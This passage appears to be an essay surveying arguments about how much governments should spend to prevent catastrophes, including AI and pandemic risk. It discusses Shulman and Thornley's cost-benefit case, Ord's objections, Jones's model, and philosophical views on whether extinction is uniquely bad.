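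The cautious version is closer to failing if we value years of life the way health economists often do. At $100,000 per year of healthy life, the benefit is about $412 billion, barely more than the cost. At $50,000, a threshold American analysts still often cite, the benefit would be half that and the package as a whole would fail. Shulman and Thornley reply that the $50,000 figure has no principled basis and that nobody has updated it for inflation since the 1990s. They believe many of the individual measures would pass anyway.

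The argument for the pandemic measures is stronger because it doesn't depend on guessing the odds of an unprecedented disaster. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, so the annual risk is about 1%. If the measures cut it to 0.8%, they are worth up to $32 billion a year, which is more than they would cost.

This argument could justify most of the package, because about $300 billion of the $319.6 billion is for pandemics. If that part pays for itself by preventing another COVID-19, only the $20 billion for nuclear war and AI still needs justifying. With the cautious values, that $20 billion would have to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by only about 0.003 percentage points, or one in 32,000. But most of the money would then go towards preventing a kind of disaster that humanity has already survived.

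### Why longtermism "overshoots"

Counting future generations would make the benefits far larger. Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government can't use the longtermist argument to set its policy, because benefits that large would justify extreme burdens on people now alive. A government that took the argument seriously could pay researchers large salaries to stop working on technologies that carried even a very small existential risk. It could build underground colonies, keep the residents permanently cut off from the rest of the world, and train them to rebuild civilisation after a catastrophe. To pay for this, it would have to raise taxes and cut public services.

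Shulman and Thornley call such a policy "democratically unacceptable", since no democratic government could maintain it. Cost-benefit analysis avoids this problem because it starts from what citizens are willing to pay. American presidents have also required agencies to do cost-benefit analysis of major regulations since the Reagan administration, and courts have struck down rules when agencies gave too little attention to costs and benefits.

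The authors argue that Americans don't already demand the programme, even though it is a good deal for them, because hardly anyone has a self-interested reason to campaign for it. A safer world would benefit many people, but each campaigner bears a large part of the burden and gets a tiny part of the benefit. People who care about future generations have an extra reason to do the work, and everyone else can benefit from it.

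The authors also claim that this policy would reduce existential risk almost as much as a strong longtermist one, so longtermists would lose little by settling for it. The best measures against AI and pandemics would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, and later ones would add less. For example, if there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, the overall risk is 1%. Safer research might halve the chance of the initial outbreak, and the observatory might halve the chance that it becomes a catastrophe. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but once one is in place, the other removes only a quarter of a point.

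This is plausible while governments spend so little. Shulman and Thornley put spending on catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year, so there should be some cheap improvements left. But their numbers for the pathogen are invented, and they don't estimate how much existential risk would remain under either policy. The claim that the two policies are "almost" the same is a judgement about how quickly returns diminish.

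They want longtermists to permanently limit what they ask of government to policies that pass a cost-benefit test. Longtermists shouldn't use cost-benefit analysis in public while privately lobbying for more than it supports, or plan to abandon it once the government has funded everything that passes. People who suspect that longtermists would impose heavy burdens on them given the chance may refuse to cooperate at all.

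### Refuges

This policy's main omission is what Shulman and Thornley call "pure longtermist goods", which do little for people now alive but improve humanity's long-term prospects. The clearest example is a refuge that might shelter a few thousand people through a catastrophe that killed everyone else. It is nearly worthless to the average citizen, who almost certainly wouldn't be inside, but it could save humanity's future because the survivors could rebuild.

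"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" proposes justifying government spending on refuges by citizens' *altruistic willingness to pay*, the amount people would give to uphold their moral commitments rather than to benefit themselves. The idea comes from the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, and it has some precedent. When the Department of Justice analysed a rule on access for disabled people, it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year for refuges, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on them.

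Some economists object to counting what people would pay to help others, because people who care about others' benefits also care about others' costs, and the two may cancel out. One reply is that future generations would benefit from the refuges without having to pay for them.

So longtermism still has a role in their policy. Longtermists can try to persuade people that the future matters, and if the public becomes willing to pay $50 instead of $5, the government should spend more. But the authors don't think longtermists should ask the government to spend more than the public is willing to pay.

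### Ord's objections

Ord read a draft of the paper and replied at length. He agreed that governments should spend much more on existential risk. He thought concern for people now alive could justify a substantial part of that spending, but doubted that it could justify all of it. Thornley answered him point by point.

Ord's simplest objection was that the same package would fail a cost-benefit test in Britain. Britain has about a fifth as many people as the United States, so it has about a fifth as many lives to save. Its government also values a life at around £2 million, which Ord took to be about a fifth of the American figure. The ratio of benefit to cost would therefore be about 25 times lower in Britain. Even in the less cautious version, the benefit would fall from 20 times the cost to 0.8 times.

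Thornley replied that countries could share the cost. On the cautious assumptions, a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but not for a coalition. Ord answered that international agreements are notoriously hard to reach, even when everyone would gain. If the case depends on them, it is harder to claim that cost-benefit analysis is enough. Thornley admitted he didn't know much about how often such agreements succeed, but offered the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as an encouraging example. According to Sunstein, the United States stood to gain from complying even if no other country did, and to gain more if others joined.

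The example helps only if some large country would start alone, and on Shulman and Thornley's figures, the United States would. Britain could then reasonably contribute its share, but it could also let the Americans pay and still get most of the benefit.

Ord also objected that a package can pass a cost-benefit test as a whole even if parts of it would fail. The package contains many separate measures, and a government can fund only some of them, or part of each. If the benefit of the whole is only 1.6 times the cost, some of the spending probably costs more than it is worth. He expected a proper analysis to support a notably more modest package in the United States and a much more modest one elsewhere.

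Thornley conceded that a fuller analysis would have to deal with this, especially since the paper says that the measures make each other less effective. But he thought that each measure would plausibly pass under more reasonable assumptions. He added a paragraph to emphasise those assumptions, and the published paper makes the same point by estimating a benefit of over 20 times the cost. This doesn't fully answer Ord, because the case for the last measure depends on how much it adds after the government has funded all the others, and nobody has estimated that.

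Ord pointed out that the risk reductions are educated guesses, and officials usually frown on a cost-benefit analysis in which a guess decides a very large sum. Thornley agreed that this was a major problem and wondered whether it would help to stress that a speculative but unbiased estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. That is true, but officials may well doubt that an estimate is unbiased when it comes from people who favour the spending. The COVID-19 argument is more useful because it is based on an observed frequency.

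Ord also doubted that cost-benefit analysis would persuade anyone outside the civil service, because many voters and politicians find it boring or even repellent, including people who would benefit from it. He thought appeals to future generations could sometimes be more popular. Thornley answered that the paper proposes a test for which policies governments should fund, and that advocates can argue for those policies without mentioning the test, appealing to future generations if that helps. Ord said that on this understanding their views were close.

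They disagreed more about overshooting. Ord denied that a longtermist has to demand vast sacrifices. We can believe that people matter equally wherever they are born without believing that a government may impoverish its own citizens to help foreigners. Similarly, we can believe that people matter equally whenever they live and still think there are limits on what a government may force anyone to give up. Ord also thinks that many moral views other than the total view already treat extinction as especially bad. His proposals are fairly mild. He estimates that the world spends less than a thousandth of a percent of its income protecting itself from existential risk. He would raise this at least a hundredfold, to more than it spends on ice cream, and perhaps eventually to 1%.

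Ord thought his long-term target was close to what Shulman and Thornley wanted, since their $400 billion was about 2% of a year's American GDP. Thornley pointed out that the $400 billion would be spent over a decade. That is about 0.2% of GDP per year, so Ord's target is five times as high.

Thornley explained that the paper targeted one particular argument: the future population will probably be enormous, its members' lives will probably be good, and more good lives make the world better. Other longtermist arguments may avoid excessive demands, but partly because they are too vague for a government to work out how much a programme must reduce the risk per $1 billion to be worth funding. Ord can reply that voters and politicians set many budgets without any such threshold, and that they can take future people into account when they do.

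The word "unacceptable" also caused some confusion. Ord thought the paper hinted that it was undemocratic to speak up for future people. Elected leaders do more than serve their voters' existing preferences, and we often admire them for it, as with the ending of slavery. Thornley said they hadn't meant to criticise advocacy, but did think it would be wrong, as well as impractical, for governments to go far beyond what citizens would pay. Ord asked about a policy that cost $10 million and saved a tenth of a life in expectation, which would be wasteful but not undemocratic. Thornley agreed, and said the objection applied only when the excess was large in absolute terms as well as in proportion. Nobody in the exchange wanted a government to impose burdens like that, so the overshooting argument mostly rules out a policy that Ord wasn't proposing.

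### Jones's model

The Stanford economist Charles Jones made a similar case for AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He begins with COVID-19, a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response, through reduced economic activity. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If people would give up that share of GDP for the smaller risk, they might want to spend at least as much on the larger one. Jones doesn't put much weight on the comparison, and notes that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

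At a value of $10 million per statistical life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. That would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year for twenty years, if the spending could remove the whole risk.

To allow for spending that works less well, Jones imagines a person who divides their income between consumption and reducing the risk. This person cares only about their own life. The best division satisfies the equation

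**s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V**

Here *s* is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, and *δ* is the chance of extinction. *V* is the value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of current consumption. At $10 million per life and consumption of $56,000 a year, *V* is about 180. *η* (eta) measures how strongly the risk responds to spending. If *η* is 0.01, spending 1% more lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level. Jones suggests 0.01 as a low value for *η* and 1% for *δ*. Multiplying *η*, *δ* and *V* gives 0.018, so the person should spend about 1.8% of their income on reducing the risk.

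In the full model, Jones assumes a single 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year. It falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5% if the person also cares about one future generation as large as the present one.

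Jones then ran ten million simulations, randomly varying the risk between 0% and 2% along with his other assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. The simulations all assumed that people have no concern for future generations. One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson 2026).

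These results are hard to reconcile with Jones's own figure of $100,000. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. According to the model, it would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only $33,000 at $10 million per life. The discrepancy appears to arise because the equation compares ten years of benefit with one year of cost, even though people spend the money every year. If we count the full cost, the rough estimate of 1.8% falls to about 0.18% a year.

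In the baseline case, no amount of spending is then worthwhile. Spending a whole year's GDP would cost $85,000 per person and lower the risk by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth $25,000 per person. Even the first dollars, which do the most good, return only about 40 cents each in benefits.

The baseline is pessimistic, so this doesn't show that the United States should spend nothing on AI safety. If the risk were 10%, at the upper end of the survey's medians, each of the first dollars spent would return about four dollars. Jones also assumes that spending lowers the risk much less than Shulman and Thornley think. In his baseline, $400 billion would lower it by less than 0.005 percentage points, while they assume 0.1 points even in their cautious version.

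But it weakens the claim that a selfish person should want to spend a great deal even if the risk is only 1%. At that level of risk, concern for others could determine whether the spending is worthwhile. Counting one future generation, as Jones does, triples the value of survival, which would bring the first dollars spent roughly to break-even.

### The moral premises of cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley don't need to assume that future generations matter, but they and Jones still have to decide whose deaths count and how to add them up.

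Ordinary cost-benefit analysis prices a catastrophe as the sum of the individual deaths. The economist Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, notes that the value of a statistical life is estimated from risks such as car accidents, which leave nearly everybody else alive. Danial Lashkari (2025), in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, also questions whether human extinction is just the death of all individuals. If the end of humanity is a further loss, the sum is too low. Treating that loss as zero is convenient for a government whose citizens disagree about it, but it is still a moral position.

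Chevalier tested the assumption against actual US spending on asteroids. She estimated that about $3 billion had roughly halved the small risk of a devastating impact. By her rough calculation, this implies that the government valued each American life at about $0.75 million, a tenth of the $7.5 million she takes as Jones's benchmark. People may think extinction is less bad than the sum of the deaths, or they may want protection but be unable to judge very small probabilities. Indifference is an unlikely explanation, since Chevalier mentions a 2023 survey in which 60% of Americans wanted asteroid defence to be a top priority for NASA.

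People pay much more to avoid other risks, but this shows that the low spending is a mistake only if preventing a death from an asteroid should be worth as much as preventing a death on the road. If what people pay is the only standard, we have no obvious way to tell a mistake from a different preference.

The calculation also depends on which country is doing it. Lowering the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would save at least five million lives worldwide, but Shulman and Thornley's main calculation counts only the 181,500 American lives. They add that saving foreigners is a further reason to act, and that the Biden administration already counted harm to foreigners when it priced carbon emissions. In Ord's British example, part of the factor of 25 comes from ignoring people abroad, and the rest from poorer people being able to pay less to stay alive. An agency may have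 good reasons to use its own citizens' willingness to pay, but few people would say that an American's death is five times as bad as a British person's.

Counting everyone equally makes the programme look like better value, though still not as good as malaria nets. If it saves five million lives for $400 billion, each one costs $80,000. With the larger reduction of 0.5 points, each costs $16,000. These figures leave out lives saved in smaller disasters. GiveWell's top charities save a life for roughly a third of the lower figure or less, so the programme would still come out worse in Lifland's comparison for donors.

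Discounting is another moral choice, at least in part. Agencies discount because money spent now could have earned a return elsewhere, and because people prefer to have good things sooner. The second reason makes sense when someone is deciding about their own life, but it is less clear why my impatience should make another person's death matter less if it happens later. A 7% rate roughly halves a benefit that is ten years away, and divides one that is a century away by almost 870. An analyst who counted people living in 2125 but kept that rate would hardly change the answer.

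The price people put on small risks may not apply to much larger ones. Researchers usually ask what people would pay to lower their risk by 1 in 10,000. Shulman and Thornley's cautious version stays near that size, since it lowers each American's risk by about 5 in 10,000 over a decade. Jones's $100,000 is the price of a risk a hundred times as large as the usual one, and most people could not pay it out of a year's income. Lashkari adds that nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe the way actuaries know the probability of a car crash. A society that dislikes this kind of uncertainty might choose the policy that does best under the worst plausible estimate, instead of averaging the estimates.

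Finally, relying on cost-benefit analysis means deciding that citizens' preferences should settle the matter. Shulman and Thornley say that longtermists have moral reasons to respect what their fellow citizens want. That view is attractive for a government spending taxpayers' money. It also means that if the public wouldn't pay anything for a refuge, the government shouldn't build one, even if it would probably allow humanity to recover. People born after the recovery can't pay for the refuge, so they count only if someone alive today cares about them.

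## The case for saying why extinction is especially bad

A refuge that sheltered a few thousand people would barely change a catastrophe's death toll. It is worth building only if it is much worse for everyone to die than for nearly everyone to die. The best-known argument that this is so comes at the very end of *Reasons and Persons*, where Parfit (1984) compares three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity.
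3. A nuclear war that kills 100%.

Parfit compares peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He says most people would see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, a claim that surveys have since tested. He thinks the difference between killing 99% and killing 100% is far larger. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and people could go on living on Earth for a billion years or more. If that whole possible history were a day, we would have lived through a fraction of a second of it. The survivors of a war that killed 99% might still live out the rest of that history, which extinction would make impossible.

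Parfit held that going from 99% of people dead to 100% is worse than going from peace to 99%. If we count only deaths, he is wrong. With eight billion people alive, the first 99% is 7.92 billion deaths and the last 1% is 80 million. To agree with Parfit, you have to think that extinction involves some further loss, large enough to make the last step worse than the first and extinction therefore *uniquely bad*. Telling people that everyone could die gives them no reason to believe this.

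Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would point to all the happiness that people would never have. The other group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness and cares about science, the arts and progress towards a just world. They would find extinction terrible because the highest achievements in these areas probably lie in future centuries. Parfit gave the example of non-religious moral philosophy, which many people had studied systematically only since about 1960.

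### Ten quadrillion lives

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom estimates that extinction would prevent 10¹⁶ (ten quadrillion) future lives, assuming Earth can sustain a billion people at a time for a billion years and each person lives for about a century. He considers this estimate conservative because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers.

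On the total view, this makes the step from 99% to 100% about 1.3 million times as bad as the step from peace to 99%, provided the survivors of the smaller war would have recovered and had all those descendants. Rendall quotes a similar estimate. But Parfit's ranking would hold with far fewer descendants. If a future life counts as much as a present one, killing the last 80 million people is worse than killing the first 7.92 billion as long as the survivors would have had more than 7.84 billion descendants, which is about one generation the size of ours.

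The large number of future lives matters when we multiply it by a small probability. Lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point saves, in expectation, 80 people now alive and 100 million of Bostrom's future lives. His larger estimates, which include minds on computers, reach 10⁵² lives. Even if this figure has only a 1% chance of being right, lowering the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth more than saving a billion people for certain.

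Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk should dominate whenever we act out of impersonal concern for humanity. His rule of thumb, "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning one without an existential catastrophe. He acknowledges that this effectively assumes the total view, with lives counting equally whenever they happen. Shulman and Thornley had calculations like these in mind when they complained that longtermism goes too far.

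### Ord's five grounds

Ord doesn't much like these sums either. In a 2020 interview about *The Precipice*, he said the argument from 10³⁰ future people had always seemed to him "a bit like a trick", similar to a proof that zero equals one where nobody can find the mistake. He added that people from the humanities are often alarmed that anyone would make moral decisions this way. He offers five grounds for protecting humanity's future and thinks that accepting any one of them gives you a reason to care.

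The reasons are easiest to tell apart when humanity ends but nobody dies early, a kind of case Ord mentions. Suppose everyone becomes infertile, and the last people die painlessly at the end of their natural lives.

The most obvious reason extinction is bad is the harm to people alive at the time. In nearly any realistic catastrophe, their lives would be cut short and they would watch everything they cared about collapse. Nanda and Alexander appeal to this harm, but apart from the despair of the dying, it adds little to the badness of the deaths themselves. The harm is mostly absent in the infertility case.

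Ord is moved most by the future, though he argues more from progress than from the number of future people. Two hundred years ago, almost everyone was desperately poor and very few people could read. Lifespans have more than doubled since. He says he wouldn't be that concerned about extinction if the trends pointed towards a dreary future. On this argument, extinction's harm includes the loss of everything later generations would have had, as well as any deaths, so the argument applies in full to the infertility case. It depends on the future being good and on counting it as a loss when people never exist.

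His argument from the past starts from Edmund Burke's idea of a partnership between generations. Without what our ancestors passed down, we couldn't make even a crude iron shovel. We can't do anything for them in return, so we owe it to later generations to pass the inheritance on, and if we let humanity end we would be the first of 10,000 generations to fail. Extinction would then break an obligation as well as kill people, whether or not unborn people lose anything. This also explains why killing everyone is different from killing 99%, since 80 million survivors could still pass on the inheritance. But we can only be at fault for disasters we could have prevented, so we would have broken no obligation if nobody could have foreseen or cured the infertility.

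Next, Ord treats humanity as a single agent with virtues and vices. A typical species lasts about a million years and ours is about 200,000 years old, so humanity is about a fifth of the way through its life. He compares it to an adolescent who is strong enough to get into trouble but plans only a few hours ahead. On this view, humanity is reckless to risk its future even if no catastrophe happens. But risking something is reckless only if it has value, so this argument depends on one of the others to explain why a long future is worth protecting.

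Finally, Earth may be the only place in the universe with life, or at least with intelligent life. If so, extinction would destroy something that exists nowhere else, and this is true in the infertility case too. This reason would be weaker if we discovered that the galaxy was full of civilisations.

People with different moral views can agree with Ord that extinction would be worse than the deaths alone, without agreeing about how much worse. A duty to our ancestors, for example, doesn't become a thousand times stronger if humanity could last a thousand times longer, and it is hard to compare with the good that bednets do. Bostrom also lists several outlooks that favour preventing existential catastrophe, and accepts that they may differ substantially about how bad it would be and what priority preventing it deserves. Their agreement supports doing more to prevent extinction. To put this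 ahead of other good causes, we still have to choose among the reasons for preventing extinction or weigh them against each other.

### MacAskill on goals and means

MacAskill gave a more practical reason for stating the ethics in his comment under *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*. He doubted that longtermists and people focused on the near term agreed about what to do. Even if they did, he thought the agreement was fragile, because more money might enter the field or the evidence might change. So he wanted advocates to promote what they fundamentally care about rather than the means that currently serve it.

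One of MacAskill's examples was telling people to eat less meat for their health. They may switch from beef to chicken, which is bad if you wanted to help animals, since it takes many more chickens to supply the same amount of meat. Another was the campaign against nuclear power in the 1970s, which left environmentalists hating what he considers one of the best clean technologies we have.

He predicted three ways in which recruiting people through fear of near-term death could go wrong:

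1. The movement would miss ways of improving the long-run future that don't involve preventing extinction. For example, AI might do what its developers want and still lock in bad values.
2. People who aren't longtermists would learn how much AI could do for them, decide that the risk was small by comparison, and try to speed it up. He said this view was already common in Silicon Valley.
3. AI progress would slow over the next ten years, and the near-term risk would no longer look so high. The recruits would wander off to other things, and the people who had recruited them would get a bad reputation.

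A longtermist has more reason to keep working on existential risk if the risk turns out to be low. One commenter observed that if the risk from AI over the next thirty years were only one in a thousand, it would still be among the most important problems for a longtermist, but not clearly so for someone who discounts the future at 5% a year.

Another commenter replied that people have to accept the arguments about AI anyway to work on AI safety, so starting with longtermism only adds another claim to accept. He thought very few people accept those arguments but choose a different problem because they don't care about future generations. He worried more about losing people who believe the danger is real but are put off when it is presented as abstract philosophy about 10³⁰ people.

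I think MacAskill's argument works best as advice to longtermists. Nanda's goal is to protect people alive today, and if the risk to them fell, he would have good reason to do something else. That would look like a failure only to someone who also cares about what happens afterwards.

A third commenter noted that the two sides also want different things from a reduction in risk. If you care about the next few decades, the risk only needs to be low during those decades. A longtermist needs it to stay low, because humanity won't have a long future if it dies out a century later.

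### How many future people to expect

The longtermist case is vulnerable in its estimate of future lives. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts the total view for the sake of argument but disputes the calculation. Bostrom's 10¹⁶ is the number of people who could live if humanity never went extinct. Suppose instead that the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, close to what some longtermists estimate for this one. Humanity then has an 80% chance of surviving one century, 64% for two, and so on. Adding these chances for all future centuries gives an expected four more centuries. At a billion people per century, that is four billion future lives.

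If there would be four billion future people, reducing extinction risk by Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point would save 40 of them in expectation, fewer than the 80 it would save among people now alive. Parfit's ranking would also be wrong on the total view, because killing the last 1% would take about 4.1 billion present and future lives, fewer than the 7.9 billion taken by killing the first 99%.

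A billion people is a low assumption. The table uses ten billion people per century for a million years, as Greaves and MacAskill do. It shows the value of the $1 billion programme that lowers this century's risk by one in a million. The same money spent on bednets would save 250,000 people.

| Risk of extinction in each century | Expected future lives | Lives saved by the programme, including people now alive |
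|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 billion | 48,000 |
| 1% | 1 trillion | 1 million |
| 0.1% | 10 trillion | 10 million |
| None | 100 trillion | 100 million |

The programme matches the bednets when the risk is about 4% per century. Above that, a donor who accepts the total view and values all future people equally should still buy bednets. A higher risk this century strengthens the case for prevention based on people now alive, but if every later century is just as dangerous, it weakens the case based on future people, because humanity can expect a shorter future.

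Thorstad also recalculates the published estimate that Lifland adapted, in which spending $250 billion removes 1% of biological risk. In the original paper's most favourable model, the cost was between $0.125 and $5 per year of life saved. If the risk from all causes is 20% in every century, and the money lowers biological risk only in this one, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health programmes.

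Ord thinks the danger is temporary, and compares it to a narrow ledge that humanity must cross to reach safer ground. He says the natural risks must be below about one in a thousand per century, or we would probably not have survived 2,000 centuries of them. If the total risk fell to that level after this century, we could expect about ten trillion future lives, and the programme would easily beat the bednets. Thorstad calls the view that the danger is temporary the "Time of Perils" hypothesis, and has argued elsewhere that it is poorly supported. It requires some explanation of why people with more powerful technology will be so much safer than we are. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser, partly through better international institutions, but he also says that its wisdom has so far grown "only falteringly, if at all".

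Another reply is that nobody knows the risk in later centuries, so we should average over the possibilities. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, discusses two estimates of the risk, 0.1% a year from the economist Nicholas Stern and a figure at least ten times lower from Yew-Kwang Ng. With ten billion people per century, Stern's estimate implies about 95 billion future lives and Ng's about a trillion. If both are equally credible, we should expect about 550 billion, which is more than half of Ng's figure and nearly six times Stern's. That is enough for the programme to do better than the bednets.

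The averaging argument is strong. Someone who is 99% sure the risk will stay at 20%, but gives humanity a 1% chance of lasting the full billion years, should expect 10¹⁴ lives even at Bostrom's low population. The philosopher Nick Beckstead, quoted in the critique, thinks it would be overconfident to give that outcome a very low probability. But a donor who follows this reasoning is relying almost entirely on the 1%, and some people will reasonably want better evidence before they let it determine their decision.

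The chance of lasting the full billion years can also be a misleading guide to how long we can expect to last. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* gives the example of a 0.001% risk per thousand years. At that rate, our chance of lasting a billion years would be less than one in 20,000. But we could still expect to last about 100 million years, which gives a tenth of Bostrom's ten quadrillion lives.

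Thorstad also questions whether the Earth's population will stay high. The average woman now has about 2.3 children, down from more than five in 1965, and most developed countries have been well below two for decades. The economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. Even 30 billion would be too few for the programme to match the bednets.

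Low fertility would affect Parfit's comparison even more. If the survivors of the 99% war also had 1.66 children per woman, they would have about 1% as many descendants as we would, perhaps 300 million. Nearly all future people would then be lost with the first 99%, so on the total view their deaths would be a far greater loss than the deaths of the last 1%. Parfit's answer depends on the survivors repopulating the Earth. Thorstad himself says in *High Risk, Low Reward* that civilisation would probably recover from such a war. People on a nearly empty planet might well have larger families.

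It would also be surprising if fertility stayed below replacement for two thousand years. Thorstad replies that washing machines, disposable nappies and shorter working hours have all failed to stop the decline, and that birth rates are falling even among the groups with the most children. He claims only that a future population far below what the Earth could support is likely enough to matter, not that the projection is certain.

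Settling space doesn't remove the problem. In a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, humanity spreads at a tenth of the speed of light, and preventing extinction does more good than work on global health if the later risk is below about 1.3% per century. If each colony instead takes a thousand years to fill up before it sends out settlers, as Thorstad assumes, the risk has to be below about 0.15%.

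### Whether possible people count

All these sums rely on the total view, which many people reject, as Lewis (2018) notes in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*. For them, losing the ten quadrillion future lives may not make extinction any worse than the deaths alone, however safe later centuries would be. A reviewer of *The Precipice* in The New York Review of Books similarly complained that Ord doesn't fully explain why we should make sacrifices for people who won't exist without those sacrifices.

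One answer is to rely on Ord's other grounds, or on Parfit's concern for science, art and justice. You can believe it would be a great loss if people never finished these projects, even if you don't think anyone has a claim to be born. But this makes the badness of extinction depend less on how many people would have lived. Someone who wants humanity to achieve a just world may care a great deal about the next thousand years and much less about whether ten billion or a hundred billion people live in them.

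Bostrom also argues from our uncertainty about what is valuable. Our present moral views may well be confused, and later generations may understand these questions better. If humanity survives, they can act on what they learn, but extinction would permanently remove that chance. You can accept this argument even if you only think the total view might be right. However, the argument doesn't establish how much we should give up in the meantime to prevent extinction.

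Even someone who accepts the total view may deny that we have a duty to bring about the best outcome. Greaves and MacAskill argue that we do have such a duty when enough is at stake, because rights and personal commitments then become insignificant by comparison. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, calls this the "Stakes Principle" and rejects it, using a well-known example. Jones is trapped under equipment in a television transmitter room, receiving painful electric shocks, and we can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for an hour. Many people think we should save him no matter how many viewers are watching.

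Mogensen argues that saving Jones doesn't have the better outcome. It would be better to spare a larger number of people pain that is only slightly less intense, and better again to spare an even larger number something a little milder. If we continue in this way, we eventually reach a crowd of annoyed football fans whose total disappointment is worse than Jones's pain. We may still have a duty to save Jones, so a very large amount of value doesn't always settle what we ought to do.

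Extinction is different because each future person would lose a whole life, which is not a trivial loss. But Greaves and MacAskill themselves consider the objection that a typical longtermist project gives each of an enormous number of possible people only a tiny chance of a large benefit. If a tiny chance counts as a trivial benefit, someone who would save Jones might also prioritize a living person who certainly needs help over all of them.

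### One outlook and a whole field

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, then researchers at Oxford and Cambridge, criticised the most influential framework in the study of existential risk, which they called the "techno-utopian approach". It combines the total view with strong longtermism and transhumanism, the hope that humanity will use technology to transform itself. They argued that this outlook does not represent what most people believe, yet had influenced how researchers define catastrophe and which remedies they recommend.

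Bostrom's classification gives them some support. He counts it as an existential catastrophe if humanity survives but never reaches "technological maturity", which means having close to the greatest possible productivity and control over nature. A peaceful and contented civilisation that stopped developing new technology and lasted until the Earth became uninhabitable would qualify, though many people would call it a success. Bostrom doesn't define existential catastrophes as bad, but he does say that permanent stagnation is comparable in seriousness to extinction, which is hard to accept unless you share much of his view of what the future is for.

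The charge is less convincing about extinction itself, because many other moral outlooks also condemn it. Ord wrote *The Precipice* partly to show this. Bostrom finds it plausible that most people would support reducing existential risk after thinking it over, in which case democratic deliberation would favour it too. Cremer and Kemp could reply that researchers should ask people before deciding what those people would support.

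They also worried that someone who thinks ten quadrillion lives are at stake could justify nearly any exceptional measure to protect them. Bostrom similarly warns that governments could use speculative risks as an excuse for aggression, oppressive security services or restrictions on civil liberties.

Cremer and Kemp recommended separating the study of how humanity might die out from the ethics of extinction, and giving the public more say in what to do about the risks. They agree with Alexander that research on extinction doesn't need longtermism. Alexander would leave the philosophy out of most conversations, but Cremer and Kemp want researchers to state their moral assumptions openly so that others can challenge them.

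## Philosophers who give other reasons, or deny that extinction is bad

Suppose everyone alive freely decides not to have children. Nobody dies early, and machines look after the last old people, who die contented about a century from now. Has anything bad happened?

People who agree that a nuclear war would be terrible disagree about this case, because it removes the deaths. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that many people think the deaths are not all that makes extinction bad. Even if humanity never goes extinct, billions of us will die, many horribly and too soon. The difference seems to be that others will outlive us, and philosophers give very different reasons why that should matter. Those reasons lead to different answers about whether extinction is much worse than near-extinction and how much anyone should give up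 to prevent it.

### Going extinct and being extinct

The philosopher Émile Torres separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On what Torres calls *equivalence views*, extinction is bad only because of any suffering or early death it involves, so it isn't bad in the childless world, which involves neither. On *further-loss views*, being extinct is also a loss in its own right. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong with one person's celibacy, but thought it would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes" if everyone refused to have children.

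Torres leans towards an equivalence view and still wants to prevent catastrophes, because killing eight billion people would be unimaginably awful. Dying out might also cause a despair that other disasters don't, because people couldn't comfort each other with the thought that the world will go on. Someone with an equivalence view can therefore think extinction is somewhat worse than its death toll, but the added despair is hardly enough to make it uniquely bad in the way Parfit thought.

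Someone who believes in a further loss but thinks it is small may want to spend less on prevention than Torres does.

### What we owe the living

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns defends an equivalence view about right and wrong. She starts from contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. Only someone with something at stake in a principle can reject it. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, it would end rational life and civilisation, it would cause pain or death, and it would traumatise people. She argues that only pain, death and trauma give a person grounds for complaint, because people who never exist can't reject anything and the loss of civilisation doesn't in itself give anyone a complaint. On her view, if everyone freely chose to be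 childless and nobody suffered, nobody would have done wrong.

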